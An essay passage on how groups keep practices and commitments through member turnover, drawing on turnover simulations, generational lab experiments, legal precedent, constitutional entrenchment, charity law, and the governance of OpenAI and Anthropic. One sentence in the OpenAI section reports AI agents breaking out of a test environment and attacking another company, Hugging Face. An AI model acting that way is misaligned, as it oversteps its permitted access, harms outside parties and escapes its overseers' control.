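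Researchers can test these expectations by replacing everybody in a group, one person at a time. If the newcomers soon do whatever they would have done on their own, that counts against the claim that roles or commitments keep a group's conduct stable. If an arbitrary practice survives after all the original members have gone, the group's conduct probably doesn't depend only on what its present members were like when they joined. On the commitment view, newcomers should also treat earlier decisions as reasons, so it would be evidence against that view if they merely copied their predecessors. The legal view predicts no particular result, because a charter is just as valid whatever the staff do. The view that the answer depends on why we ask doesn't predict one either.

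Such experiments test whether a group still pursues its goals and honours its commitments. They can't settle whether it is the same entity, because a defender of the member view can always reply that one set of people taught its habits to another.

### What newcomers learn from

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, among others, argued that organisations mostly follow routines and only occasionally calculate what would be best. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, treat these routines as a kind of memory. They count rules, procedures and technologies as routines, along with the beliefs and culture that support them. People repeat what seems to have worked until it becomes routine, and newcomers then learn the routine without the history behind it. Suppose the pump maker once lost a large customer because of leaking seals, and has since run every pump for an hour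 before shipping it. An inspector who joins thirty years later learns to do this test but may never hear about the customer.

A newcomer can learn some of her job from written records, such as manuals, accounts and files. Records cost little to keep, but somebody has to write them, and people leave out whatever seems too expensive or too unimportant to write down. Other parts of her job are hard to put into words. An experienced inspector may hear that a bearing is worn without being able to say how, and a newcomer learns to hear it by working next to him. Levitt and March note that craft-based organisations rely more on this tacit knowledge than bureaucracies do.

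Staff also know who knows what. The inspector's colleagues, for example, can tell her which engineer remembers the old ship pumps. This knowledge goes out of date when the engineer leaves and is lost when the colleagues leave, and a list of job titles is a poor substitute for it.

Finally, an organisation can choose recruits who already fit in, or train recruits until they do. It is often hard to tell which has happened, but selection alone can't explain why most police officers, as Levitt and March report, come to act and think in recognisably police-like ways even when these differ greatly from what first attracted them to the job.

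The carriers fail in some conditions. Levitt and March mention large numbers of newcomers, recruits who belong to a profession with its own standards, and weak control over distant branches. An influx of newcomers seems to be part of why one old army custom disappeared. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the United States Army addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, recount that the old soldiers at first taught this to conscripts with some success, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still spoke that way. The army had taken in a great many civilians. These recruits also had better chances of becoming officers, and nobody talked like that in civilian life. *Tradition in Organizations* proposes explaining such changes by the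 interests and power of a tradition's custodians, who in this case were the old soldiers, by then a small minority.

### A model of an organisation and its recruits

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a computer simulation to show that some staff turnover can make an organisation better informed. If routines, memory and culture carried knowledge perfectly, turnover would make no difference to what the organisation knows.

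The simulated world consists of thirty facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty members have a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. These beliefs are random at the start, so on average the members know nothing. The organisation also has a code, its official set of beliefs, which begins with no opinion on anything. Nobody observes the facts directly. Two things happen in each period:

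- Members learn from the code. If a member disagrees with it about some fact, she adopts its belief with probability *p₁*. When *p₁* is 0.9 she nearly always gives in at once. When it is 0.1 she has a 35% chance of still disagreeing after ten periods, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.
- The code changes to match the members who are right about more facts than it is. Let *k* be the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code about a fact, minus the number who agree. If *k* is positive, the code keeps its old belief with probability (1 − *p₂*)ᵏ. If *p₂* is 0.5 and five of them disagree while two agree, *k* is 3 and the probability is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

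When membership is fixed, everyone eventually shares the code's beliefs, including the false ones, and learning stops. The final code is better when members are slow to adopt it, because it can improve only by changing to match members who disagree with it.

March then added turnover. In each period, every member has a certain probability of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Newcomers know less, on average, than the people they replace. But what the old members know is already in the code, while a newcomer occasionally happens to be right where the code is wrong. A moderate amount of turnover therefore improves the code if members adopt it quickly. If they adopt it slowly, their beliefs already differ widely, and turnover only makes the code worse. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more realistic features to the simulation, also finds that a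 little turnover helps and compensates when members adopt the code too fast.

The effect of turnover is larger when the world changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of switching value in each period, or about sixty switches in a hundred periods. With no turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell until it was no better than guessing. With 10% turnover, it stayed at a moderate level. At that rate, about five people leave in each period, so roughly 500 recruits join over a hundred periods, and the founders have probably all left by the fiftieth period.

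The first of these two organisations eventually preserves its beliefs perfectly, but they become useless. The second has to keep changing its beliefs and stays fairly well informed. If the founders' goal was to understand the world, their successors in the second organisation serve that goal better, although they share fewer of the founders' beliefs.

March built the code into the simulation, so the results can't show that real organisations have anything like it. He warns that the benefit depends on how the organisation recruits. If it hires people who already agree with the code, they bring little that could correct it, so careful selection protects the organisation's existing practices, including its mistakes.

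### A false belief about a light

A still point of light in a dark room seems to move. In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell used this illusion to start a false tradition and see how long it would last. As MacNeil and Sherif describe the experiment, people sat together in the dark and said aloud how far they thought the light had moved. Left to themselves, they said about 4 inches on average. In other groups, between one and three members were the experimenters' plants, who always said 15 or 16 inches. After each round, or "generation", a newcomer replaced one member, until all the plants had gone.

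The estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every version, and the number of plants made little clear difference. But the exaggeration outlasted the last plant by several generations, according to *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004). Jacobs and Campbell thought it declined partly because each newcomer's estimates were slightly lower than those of the people he learned from. According to *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014), Jacobs and Campbell concluded more generally that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary belief, so any belief that lasts must have some value of its own.

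MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the plants had been too implausible, because their estimates hardly varied, while people's own estimates usually vary over about 7 inches. In MacNeil and Sherif's own experiment, each group began with three plants and one newcomer, and the plants spread their estimates over 7 inches. These ranged from 9 to 15 inches in the moderate version, centred on 12, and from 15 to 21 in the extreme version, centred on 18. The members were boys aged 16 to 19, who each made thirty estimates per generation. One plant left after each of the first three generations, and eight generations without plants followed.

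| Generation without plants | Moderate: median estimate (inches) | Moderate: within the plants' range | Extreme: median estimate (inches) | Extreme: within the plants' range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.2 | 91% | 16.5 | 63% |
| 2nd | 10.5 | 83% | 12.5 | 28% |
| 4th | 9.5 | 72% | 7.7 | 5% |
| 6th | 8.2 | 37% | 6.5 | 1% |
| 8th | 7.5 | 27% | 6.0 | 2% |

The fourth row of results matters less than the third for comparing the views. If the longest-serving boy left each time, nobody in the fourth generation had ever heard a plant speak. Yet 72% of the estimates in the moderate groups still fell within the plants' range. Groups that never had plants settled at a median of about 4.5 inches, so the boys would not have made these estimates on their own.

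We can estimate how fast the traditions decayed by assuming that the gap between a group's estimate and the natural one shrinks by the same fraction each generation, as the number of original staff does in a firm with random turnover. In the moderate groups the gap fell from 6.7 inches to 3.0 over seven steps, or about 11% a generation. In the extreme groups it fell from 12.0 to 1.5, or about 26% a generation. The gap would then halve about every six generations in the moderate groups and every two and a bit in the extreme ones. These rates are very approximate because there were only two groups of each kind.

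On this pattern both traditions would eventually vanish, which supports the member view in the long run. Other experiments had similar results. Dallinger's *Transmitting functions*, a guide to software for running such studies, describes an experiment in which each person learned how one quantity depends on another and then took a test, and the next person learned from their answers. Along the chain, the answers drifted back to what the learners had tended to believe beforehand. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Studying Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory*, discuss an argument that even very weak biases in learners can reshape a whole language over many generations.

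But practices in a firm may last longer than these figures suggest, because employers can train, promote and dismiss people, whereas nobody in the dark room had any power over a newcomer who said 4 inches. MacNeil and Sherif add that their subjects had no personal stake in the answer, unlike people in politics or religion, where attitudes can outlive the conditions that once suited them.

### Practices that newcomers have no reason to change

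In the light experiments, the tradition conflicted with what people were inclined to say anyway, but many of an organisation's practices involve no such conflict because several alternatives would work equally well.

In 1971 Weick and Gilfillan tested practices of this kind with groups of three men. Each man offered a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. The men couldn't communicate, so they needed a procedure. To reach 12, for instance, each might offer 4, or one might always offer 0 while the other two each offered 6. By MacNeil and Sherif's account, at least 25 procedures were possible, and the experimenters started some groups with an easy one and others with a complicated one. The complicated procedures gave way to simpler ones by the fourth generation. The easy procedures lasted through all eleven generations, although others were just as easy.

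Eleven generations are enough to replace a group of three several times over, and nothing about the newcomers explains why they used one easy procedure rather than another. This result is the hardest to explain on the member view. Each man probably did conform for his own reasons, as a defender of that view might say, because the numbers wouldn't add up if he alone did something else. But the procedure he had to conform to was one that other people had been using before he came. The experiment is weaker evidence that members teach each other, because the experimenters, like a staff manual, gave every newcomer the group's procedure.

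Practices also last longer when people can't easily judge whether a change would improve them. Caldwell and Eve asked a hundred people to build towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay and paid them by height. The builders formed twenty chains of five, and each saw photographs of the previous two towers but never met the people who built them. (An AI instance that knows earlier work only from files is in a similar position.) The first photographs showed an experimenter's towers, which had either a square "cubic" design or a three-legged "tripod" design.

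Builders in half the chains heard that their towers would have to survive tests of strength before anyone measured them. There were no tests, but the builders believed that an unusual design might cost them money. Caldwell and Eve scored every tower from 0 to 4 for its resemblance to the original design. The third, fourth and fifth builders had never seen the original. When they expected tests, their towers averaged 2.5 in the cubic chains and 1.9 in the tripod chains. When they didn't, their towers averaged 1.1 and 1.4, and were no closer to their own chain's original design than to the other chains' original.

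Cubic towers were shorter, so builders who copied them earned less. Caldwell and Eve expected people to abandon the cubic design especially fast when the pay was predictable, but they found no clear sign of this. They excluded two chains recruited at a science centre, where the story about the tests was less believable, but including them doesn't change which differences are statistically significant. If the same thing happens in organisations, a university's teaching methods should outlast a sales team's, because it takes much longer to find out whether a change in teaching has worked.

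### Passing on a practice that pays

Members of real organisations talk to recruits and stand to gain from their cooperation. Baum and colleagues tried to reproduce this with 278 students. In groups of four, the students had to agree whether to solve an anagram on a red card or a blue one. Red paid each student 10 cents, while blue paid 25 cents but was followed by a wait of 1, 2 or 3 minutes, depending on the session. An anagram took about a minute, so with a 3-minute wait each student could earn 25 cents from blue or 40 cents from red every four minutes. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving student, for 10 to 15 generations.

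With the 3-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. A 1-minute wait made blue slightly better, but the preference for blue was weak and kept changing. Existing members always instructed newcomers, usually as soon as they sat down, and sometimes chose the worse colour once to show them what happened.

The groups mostly settled on what paid best, but Baum and colleagues observed that few students had worked it out alone. Most showed little curiosity about how the payments worked, and usually one person guessed the length of the wait and started the others giving accurate advice. Some students who kept choosing red had never seen anybody choose blue. A group's habit of chatting also often depended on whether a talkative person happened to join, and the habit continued after that person had left.

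This evidence fits a modest version of the role and commitment views, in which people start a practice and the group's way of dealing with newcomers keeps it going. It doesn't show that a group can keep a practice indefinitely against its members' interests. For example, several groups began trying out letters with pencil and paper, and newcomers learned the practice for a few generations, but it seldom made anyone faster and it always died out.

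### Evidence from factories and workplaces

A laboratory group lasts for a few hours and has no history. Aircraft factories provide evidence on a larger scale. Researchers in the 1930s and during the Second World War found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as a factory built more of them. Levitt and March give the approximate formula:

*Cₙ* = *C₁* × *n*⁻ᵃ

*C₁* is the cost of the first airframe, *Cₙ* is the cost of the *n*th, and *a* is a constant that varies by industry and product. If *a* were 0.32, each doubling of output would cut the cost by about a fifth. If the first airframe took 1,000 hours to build, the second would take about 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 510.

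Levitt and March report that in most studies the total amount produced explains more of this improvement than the experience of individual workers does. So a good part of what a factory learns seems to lie outside its longest-serving workers, for example in its tools, layout or division of tasks, and should remain when they leave. Organisations can still lose this knowledge, and they have difficulty recovering what they haven't used for a long time.

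Deliberate changes to working life have tended to last less well. Goodman and Dean (1982), in *Creating Long-Term Organizational Change*, reviewed a decade of projects meant to raise productivity and make work more satisfying, such as letting a team of workers plan its own tasks and swap jobs. Many began well but often didn't last. This isn't direct evidence about turnover, since a project can also fade while the same people stay.

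Goodman and Dean call a practice institutionalised when several people perform it, it persists over time and it doesn't depend on any particular individual. Zucker (1987) similarly describes institutional practices as rule-like and built into formal structures that aren't tied to particular people. Both descriptions fit the structuralist view, but the short life of so many projects suggests that putting a practice on the organisation chart is not enough to make newcomers continue it.

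### A practice without its purpose

The pump maker began its hour-long test to avoid shipping pumps that leak. If it now buys better seals, the test may no longer serve that goal, but an inspector who learned only the routine can't know that and keeps running it.

A practice can also change a great deal without necessarily becoming less established, according to Goodman and Dean. They describe a workplace where each worker on one shift talked to his counterpart on the next. In the second year the workers talked only if there were production problems, and later a crew appointed one person to talk to the other crews' representatives. Presumably each crew could still learn what it needed to know from the previous one.

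Practices outlive their purposes for several reasons. One is that people become skilled at them. Levitt and March describe a "competency trap", in which people become so good at an inferior procedure that a better one, which they have hardly practised, gives them worse results. Their example is the standard typewriter keyboard. Another reason is that a practice can acquire a new use. MacNeil and Sherif blame the oddities of English spelling mainly on Norman scribes who wrote English sounds by French conventions. Nobody wants to follow those conventions today, but readers now recognise words by their spelling, so changing it would make English harder for them to read.

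People may also fail to notice that a practice is defeating its purpose. In two of Baum's trial runs, with a 2-minute wait, the groups got stuck choosing blue, although red would have earned them more. When the experimenter eventually made them choose red a few times, they usually failed to notice that there was no wait afterwards and went straight back to blue, though they presumably still wanted to make money. These were only two groups, and blue was tempting anyway because it paid more immediately.

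Psychologists disagree about whether people have to understand a practice to pass it on. Caldwell and Millen report that Michael Tomasello thinks they do, at least if each generation is to improve on the last. Cecilia Heyes thinks the practice instead needs protection from each learner's own trial and error. She cites budgerigars that had watched another bird reach hidden food with either its beak or its foot. They copied the method they had seen for two trials, but after that the beak and foot groups no longer differed. An employer's rules and inspections could protect a practice even if the staff didn't know what the rules were for.

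That would be enough for the role view, which requires only that people keep doing the job. The commitment view also requires D, E and F to regard the June decision as a reason for what they do. Goodman and Dean distinguish knowing how to do something and doing it from liking it, agreeing that it is appropriate and sharing the values behind it. They count a practice as institutionalised only when people at least agree that it is appropriate. An inspector who runs the test because her manager is watching has not reached that point.

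The light and tower experiments recorded only estimates and designs, so they don't show whether anybody felt bound by what earlier members had done. Baum's experiment comes closer to showing this, because the students discussed what to do and gave newcomers reasons. In the sessions with longer waits, about 10% of what members told newcomers was false information that the researchers called mythology, such as the claim that the wait lasted five minutes, compared with 4% in the sessions with the shortest wait. Even the true reasons were mostly about how to earn more money, which the newcomers already wanted to do.

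## Can a group bind its future members? Precedent, entrenchment and charters

The students in Baum's experiment mostly passed on advice that newcomers were glad to have. Judges, constitution-makers and founders of charities have a harder task, because they want later members to keep a rule even when those members think it is a mistake.

Whether a group can bind its future members depends on why they would keep an old commitment. The commitment may have authority, so that present members have a reason to follow it just because the group adopted it. Or it may last only while they agree with it, in which case the old decision adds nothing to what they would do anyway. The two possibilities differ in practice only when members disagree with the commitment, as the party's newcomers did about defence. A commitment can have authority even if nobody can force members to keep it.

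### Precedent

The *ratio* of a case, the legal rule that the judges needed to decide it, binds later courts. The judges' other remarks may persuade later judges but do not bind them. If the facts of a new case differ in a way that takes it outside the rule, the later judges "distinguish" the old case and leave its rule standing. Otherwise they have to follow the rule, unless they have the power to overrule it.

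The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, went through all these steps in cases about injured children. In 1929 it held that a colliery was not liable for the death of a four-year-old trespasser in its machinery, because an occupier's only duty to trespassers was not to hurt them deliberately or recklessly. A year later it ruled in favour of two children hurt by similar machinery. It distinguished the earlier case because workmen had started the machinery although they knew that children were usually playing there. In 1972 it abandoned the old rule in the case of a six-year-old who had got through a broken railway fence and burned himself on a live rail.

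In 1898 the House of Lords ruled that its own decisions bound it, so that only Parliament could correct its mistakes. In July 1966 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, announced in a Practice Statement that the Lords would treat past decisions as "normally binding" but depart from one "when it appears right to do so". He explained that following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law. The Lords would bear in mind the danger of upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

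In 1966 the Law Lords announced that they would no longer be bound by the rule of 1898, which required them to follow their own past decisions. If that rule had authority over them, it is hard to see how an announcement could release them from it. The rule seems to have lasted exactly as long as the judges accepted it. But they did not treat every precedent this way. They rarely used their new power to depart from past decisions, and sometimes followed decisions they thought were wrong.

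In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), three justices of the United States Supreme Court suggested that they might have reservations about *Roe v. Wade* but kept its central holding, partly because it was a precedent. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), five justices overruled both cases. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, considered how serious the error was, how well the earlier decisions were reasoned, whether their rule was workable, how it affected other areas of law, and how far people had relied on it. The three dissenters answered that nothing had changed since 1992 except the Court's membership. Clarence Thomas was the only justice who sat in both cases, and he voted against *Roe* each time.

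Still, the dissenters thought the Court could sometimes overrule a precedent, and they agreed that it had been right to overrule its old decision allowing racial segregation. Both sides accepted that a court needs a better reason for overruling a case than disagreement with it, but the present justices decide whether the reason is good enough. Precedent can make a new majority hesitate and explain itself, and in 1992 it probably changed the result, but it cannot stop a majority determined to overrule.

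### Entrenchment

Constitution-makers often try to leave less to their successors' judgment. Article V of the United States Constitution requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress to propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the state legislatures to ask for a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify it. Any thirteen states can therefore block an amendment, and the thirteen least populous have less than 5% of the country's people.

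A rule that requires a supermajority works only if a simple majority cannot get round it. In 2011 the British Parliament passed an Act under which the House of Commons generally needed a two-thirds vote to call an early election. In 2019 the government repeatedly failed to get two-thirds, so Parliament set an election date by passing another Act, which needed only a simple majority.

Some drafters try to put a rule beyond amendment. Article V of the US Constitution forbids any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The article does not expressly protect this ban from amendment, so the states could perhaps repeal it first and then change the Senate. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, protects much more. Two-thirds of both legislative chambers can make most amendments, but they may not touch human dignity, the principles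 of democracy and the rule of law, or the country's division into states that share in making federal law. The drafters remembered that Hitler had gained dictatorial powers in 1933 through a two-thirds vote.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates Article 79(3), so the founders' commitment depends on how later judges read it. In 2004 the court upheld an amendment that let the police bug homes, although two judges thought it violated human dignity. Article 146 also allows the German people to replace the Basic Law with a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether the principles protected by Article 79(3) would still limit them if they did.

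### Charters

The founders of a company or charity can write its purpose into its charter. In 1875 the House of Lords held that a company whose purposes included making railway carriages could not contract to finance a railway in Belgium. The contract was void because it fell outside the company's purposes, and even a unanimous vote of the shareholders could not make it valid. Most business companies now adopt purposes so wide that this problem does not arise, but a charity's purposes still limit what its own trustees may do with it. The Dartmouth College charter, by contrast, protected the college from interference by a legislature.

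Trustees or members might obey a purpose clause for years and then close the organisation and share out its money. An asset lock prevents this. A British community interest company, for example, may transfer assets only if it receives full value, the recipient also has an asset lock, or the transfer is for the benefit of the community. It also cannot convert into an ordinary company.

Under the cy-près rule, from the law French for "as near as possible", a court can replace a permanent charitable purpose with a new one close to it. Traditionally, the old purpose must have become impossible or impracticable, and the donor must have had a broader charitable aim. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help fugitive slaves. After the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, a Massachusetts court redirected the money to educating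 freed people in the South and helping poor Black people in and around Boston.

A charity can't change its purpose just because another would be more useful. Beryl Buck left oil shares to benefit Marin County, a rich county near San Francisco. Their value rose from about $10 million to several hundred million, and the foundation managing the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a California court refused, because the money could still do good in Marin. English law is more flexible and also allows a change when the original purpose no longer makes suitable and effective use of the money. But neither rule would let the trustees of the village charity switch from schools to hospitals simply because they came to prefer hospitals.

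### For and against self-binding

The political theorist Jon Elster gave this debate its main image in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him steer onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Elster calls this precommitment: doing something now to make it more likely that one will act later as one now thinks best. A nation might similarly protect free speech in calm times because it expects to want censorship in a panic.

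Stephen Holmes argued in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) that constitutional rules give people powers as well as limits. Voters cannot decide anything without rules about who votes and how to count the votes, and a generation that inherits such rules can get on with other business. This is a strong argument for keeping procedures stable, but a much weaker one for a clause that forbids a particular policy.

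In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast describe how the English state became able to borrow more by giving up the power to default at will. Lenders had good reason to distrust English kings. Charles II, for example, had suspended payments to his bankers in 1672. After the Revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and had shown that it could remove a king, so lenders could believe the government's promises to repay. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while interest on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

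Later research complicates this account. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that borrowing stayed expensive for decades after 1688. David Stasavage argued in 2003 that it mattered which party governed, because lenders trusted the Whigs, whose supporters included many of the state's creditors, more than they trusted the Tories. If he is right, the debt was safe largely because the people in power wanted to pay it, and less because of the new institutions.

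Jeremy Waldron attacked the comparison with Ulysses in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will disturb his judgment, but people who disagree about abortion or free speech are usually thinking clearly. Waldron imagines Bridget, who wavers between religious belief and doubt. When she believes, she locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key. If she later asks for it back and the friend refuses, he is taking sides between two of her considered views. The problem is worse in a group, because what the winners of a vote call self-control also binds the people who voted against them and generations not yet born.

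Elster came to share much of this doubt. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he wrote that he had taken the analogy between individuals and societies too far. Constitution-makers often want to bind their opponents, and he quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people try to bind only others. A society that wants to bind itself also has nothing outside it to hold it to its commitment.

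Waldron's complaint about generations is strongest if a group is just its members, because after complete turnover the people under the rule are not the people who made it. Someone who thinks the nation is one lasting agent can reply that it bound itself, but this doesn't answer the example of Bridget, who is one person throughout and may still reconsider. An agent's persistence therefore cannot give its old resolutions authority. A promise to somebody else is different because only its recipient can release the person or group that made it, so the English state's debts make a better case for self-binding than a ban on some policy does.

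### How long constitutions last

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within eighteen years and eight months. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years. Madison replied that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, and that regular expiry would make property and government insecure.

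In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton measured how long constitutions last, using data on 935 constitutions in more than 200 countries from 1789 to 2005. They count a constitution as replaced when the makers of the new one do not claim to follow the old one's amendment procedure. The typical life expectancy is, by coincidence, also about nineteen years, nearly twice the half-life of the listed companies that Daepp and colleagues studied. Only about a fifth of constitutions last fifty years.

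How long a constitution lasts depends on its design as well as on wars, coups and other crises. Constitutions lasted longer when more groups had a part in making and enforcing them, when they were fairly easy to amend, and when they were detailed. The finding about amendment suggests that heavy entrenchment can shorten a constitution's life, because people who cannot amend it may replace it. These are correlations, however, and a stable country may find it easier both to amend its constitution and to keep it. The American Constitution has lasted more than two centuries although it is short and very hard to amend. Judges have adapted it through interpretation, which may have reduced the need for amendments.

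### OpenAI and the attorneys general

The AI company OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It later did business through a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2024 news emerged of a plan to end the nonprofit's oversight of that business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and leave the nonprofit in control.

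*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the conditions. The new corporation has the same mission as the nonprofit, which alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

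The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains similar terms and names a court in San Francisco to settle disputes. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, so a future board could release itself only if the attorney general at the time agreed. The terms also leave a way out, because the nonprofit controls the corporation only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up. It must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or of mission. The agreement does not give the attorney general an express veto, but he keeps his other legal powers.

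Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of critics, called the result contrary to the charitable mission but much better than the original plan. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. There is now some evidence in the trial testimony of Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, who said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

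The same coalition doubts that this oversight is enough. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, and it is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs. The nonprofit's directors are supposed to restrain the corporation, but according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the eleven also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI appointed the second of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline.

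Hardly anyone else could have enforced the founding commitment. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are all of humanity. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had put in $38 million, sued on the ground that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that an advisory jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitment. This is more a case of outsiders binding a group than of a group binding itself, because the attorneys general got as much as they did through the power charity law already gave them over the nonprofit's assets.

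### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Another AI company, Anthropic, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

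Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that the strongest safeguards might be beyond any single company. The new safety goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic promises to grade its own progress toward them.

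One board member, quoted by Semafor, contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Critics can reply that competitive pressure is exactly what the pledge was meant to resist. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* attributed the change to growing profit incentives and concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now lacked a robust commitment against releasing AI that they judged highly dangerous. But Anthropic, unlike Ulysses, had to consider what its rivals would do. If a pause by one company really would make everyone less safe, keeping the pledge would have defeated its purpose, and the cy-près rule exists for such cases. However, trustees must convince a court before they can use that rule, whereas Anthropic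 decided for itself.

The dispute is partly about what kind of commitment the company made. Anthropic says it always meant the policy to be a living document, while its critics treat the promise to pause as a pledge in Pettit's sense, which the company can't excuse breaking by saying it changed its mind. The changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years, which fits the company's description, but it doesn't show that people who relied on the central promise should have expected the company to drop it.

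Staff turnover explains little here, since Dario Amodei was chief executive in both 2023 and 2026. The policy was voluntary, and no outsider seems to have had a legal right to make Anthropic pause. Its directors could have insisted on the pledge, but Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in *TIME*. A California law, SB 53, now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking it. But each company writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic meets the law's publication requirement with a document separate from the voluntary policy.

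On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no particular danger had prompted the training delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed legislation to regulate its pace and wrote that Anthropic hoped to formalise its own steps over time. For now, the people who decided to slow down can still reverse that decision.

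## Who owes the debts when a group splits, merges or starts again

Unlike Anthropic's voluntary pledge to pause, a debt gives a creditor a legal right to payment, so a company can't cancel it by changing its mind. But the company can sell its business to another company and close down, or split in two and leave the debt with the poorer half. Whether the creditor then gets paid depends on whether the debt stays with the legal person that took it on or passes to whoever now runs the business, to the people who were in charge, or to whoever holds the assets the lender was counting on. While a company carries on, it still has its business, managers and assets, so nobody has to choose among these options.

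Diamantis points out that "successor" can mean a company that emerges from a reorganisation or a company that inherits an earlier one's duties, and that lawyers usually conflate the two. This tends to obscure the choice of who owes the debts.

### Buying a business without its debts

A company that changes owners through a sale of its shares is still the same legal person and still owes its debts, as Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind* (2026) explains. In the United States, however, someone who buys a company's assets can usually take the factory, the name and the customers without the debts. The Supreme Court of California, in *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977), listed four exceptions, and most states recognise these or similar ones:

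- **Assumption:** the buyer agreed, expressly or by implication, to take on the debts.
- **De facto merger:** the sale amounts to a merger, for example because the buyer pays entirely in its own shares, which go straight to the seller's shareholders as the seller closes.
- **Mere continuation:** the buyer is only the seller carrying on.
- **Fraud:** the purpose of the sale was to escape the seller's debts.

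The general rule is fairer than it may sound. If a business worth 4 million sells for 4 million, the seller's creditors can claim the cash instead. The rule also makes businesses easier to sell, since buyers don't have to worry about debts they didn't know about.

In California, the "mere continuation" test is much narrower than a general test of whether two companies are the same. Alad Corporation, a ladder maker, sold its plant, stock, name and goodwill in 1968 for more than $207,000 and dissolved within two months. The buyer set up another Alad Corporation, which made the same ladders with the same workers, machines and designs, and did not tell customers about the change. Earlier California courts had found a mere continuation only if the seller's creditors did not get the benefit of an adequate price, or if the two companies shared officers, directors or shareholders. Neither was true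 of Alad, so the court held that the second company was not a mere continuation of the first.

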